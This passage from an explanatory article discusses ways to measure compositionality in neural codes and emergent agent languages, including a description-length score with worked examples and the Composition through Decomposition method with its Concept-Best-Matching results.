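- K(p), the length of the description of the language, which says how probable each sentence is
- K(W|p), the length of the sentences themselves
- K(f), the length of the rule
- K(Z|W, f), the length of the corrections needed where the rule gets a code wrong

The definition uses whichever language, sentences and rule make the whole program shortest, so the experimenter doesn't choose the symbols. For a large version of the sum-and-difference code, the symbols would be words for sums and differences.

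In an invented example, ten colours and ten shapes are equally common across 10,000 inputs. Each stored vector takes 1,000 bits, the rules make no errors, and we ignore the few bits needed for the language and for an instruction such as "add".

| Code | Bits for sentences | Bits for rule | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same vector for every input | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Arbitrary vector for each combination | 66,439 | 100,000 | 1.7 |
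| Colour vector plus shape vector | 66,439 | 20,000 | 4.3 |
| Arbitrary vector for each colour, shape ignored | 33,219 | 10,000 | 4.3 |

A constant code gets the lowest possible score, although its tree reconstruction error is zero. The code with an arbitrary vector for each combination scores low because its rule is a long lookup table. But a short lookup table scores well. The last code combines nothing, yet it ties with the additive code because its sentences carry half as much information and its rule is half as long.

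The score also depends on the number of inputs. With a million inputs, the total length of the sentences grows but the lookup table doesn't, so the second code's score rises from 1.7 to 67. Noise in the codes would limit this effect, because the corrections would grow too. Scores are therefore comparable only for datasets of the same size.

Nobody can compute C(Z) exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated it for artificial codes whose generating program they knew. They sketched a way to estimate it for real networks but didn't try it. They estimated only a simpler version in which the sentences are given, so the experimental results don't yet include the discovery of concepts.

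They applied this version to pairs of communicating agents, with the speaker's messages as the sentences and the objects' attributes as Z. To estimate K(Z|W), they had a network predict each object from its message after training only on earlier objects, and added up the bits needed to correct its predictions. If messages follow a simple rule, the predictions soon become accurate and the total stays small.

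Ordinary training produced languages with a score of 1, which Elmoznino and colleagues take to mean that the mapping from messages to objects is entirely arbitrary. Iterated learning, in which new agents repeatedly learn from the messages of the previous generation, produced languages with higher scores. The ranking is plausible, but "entirely arbitrary" is too strong. The estimate can only overstate K(Z|W), so a score of 1 may also mean that the network failed to find a rule.

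### Learning words from shared features

Communication games offer another way to find concepts, since agents can learn a word for whatever several targets have in common. Composition through Decomposition (*CTD*; Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) trains a speaker with a codebook, a list of learned vectors that serve as words. In the "decompose" stage, the speaker sees several targets that share one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It averages its representations of them and sends the nearest word in the codebook. If the representations are roughly additive, averaging keeps "blue" and blurs the shapes. In the "compose" stage, the speaker describes combinations such as "blue triangle" with several words from the same codebook.

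To check what the words mean, the researchers use a test from *Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024). It counts how often each word occurs with each concept, then pairs words with concepts one to one to maximize the pairs' total count. The score is this total divided by the number of words or concepts in each example, whichever is larger, summed over all examples, so it is at most 1. Suppose a speaker sends "k m" for a blue triangle and "m p" for a red one. Pairing "m" with triangle, "k" with blue and "p" with red gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 out of 4, a score of 1.

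The pairing works as a small dictionary and reveals synonyms and words with several meanings. But it can detect only the concepts on the experimenter's list. For the nine objects at the start, a speaker with one word for each sum and one for each difference would score 6 out of 18, the lowest possible score for a language with six words and two different words per message.

In the 2024 tests with rules of up to four concepts, the best matching scores were 0.55 for pictures of shapes and 0.24 for artificial objects with five attributes. These are the results with the codebook, all on combinations absent from training:

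| Data | Measure | Compose only | Decompose only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial objects | Accuracy | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Matching | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pictures of shapes | Accuracy | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| | Matching | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of digits | Accuracy | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| | Matching | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| QR codes | Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
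| | Matching | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The results in the middle column are the most impressive, because those agents were never trained to describe combinations. The perfect result for artificial objects is less surprising than it looks, since the input is already a few-hot list of their attributes. The shapes and digits are pictures, so the agents had to extract the concepts themselves. Results on photographs of everyday scenes were less clear.

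The QR codes are a useful control because they encode the same five attributes as the artificial objects, but no part of the picture corresponds to an attribute. Agents trained only to compose were right 98% of the time on new combinations, although their words hardly matched the attributes. Perhaps the words described patterns of black and white squares, which would be sensible concepts for these pictures.

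When the decompose stage used one target instead of two, the codebook agents' matching scores on the artificial objects fell to nearly random levels. This supports the idea that agents isolate a concept by finding what different objects share.

The experimenter decides what the targets have in common. In the decompose stage, every set of targets shares exactly one concept from a known list, the codebook has as many words as there are concepts, and the messages are as long as the phrases they should express. Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a basic set of concepts, and they leave finding one without supervision to future work. If each colour and shape had a number, and the targets shared the sum of those numbers instead of a colour, the same training would presumably produce words for sums.
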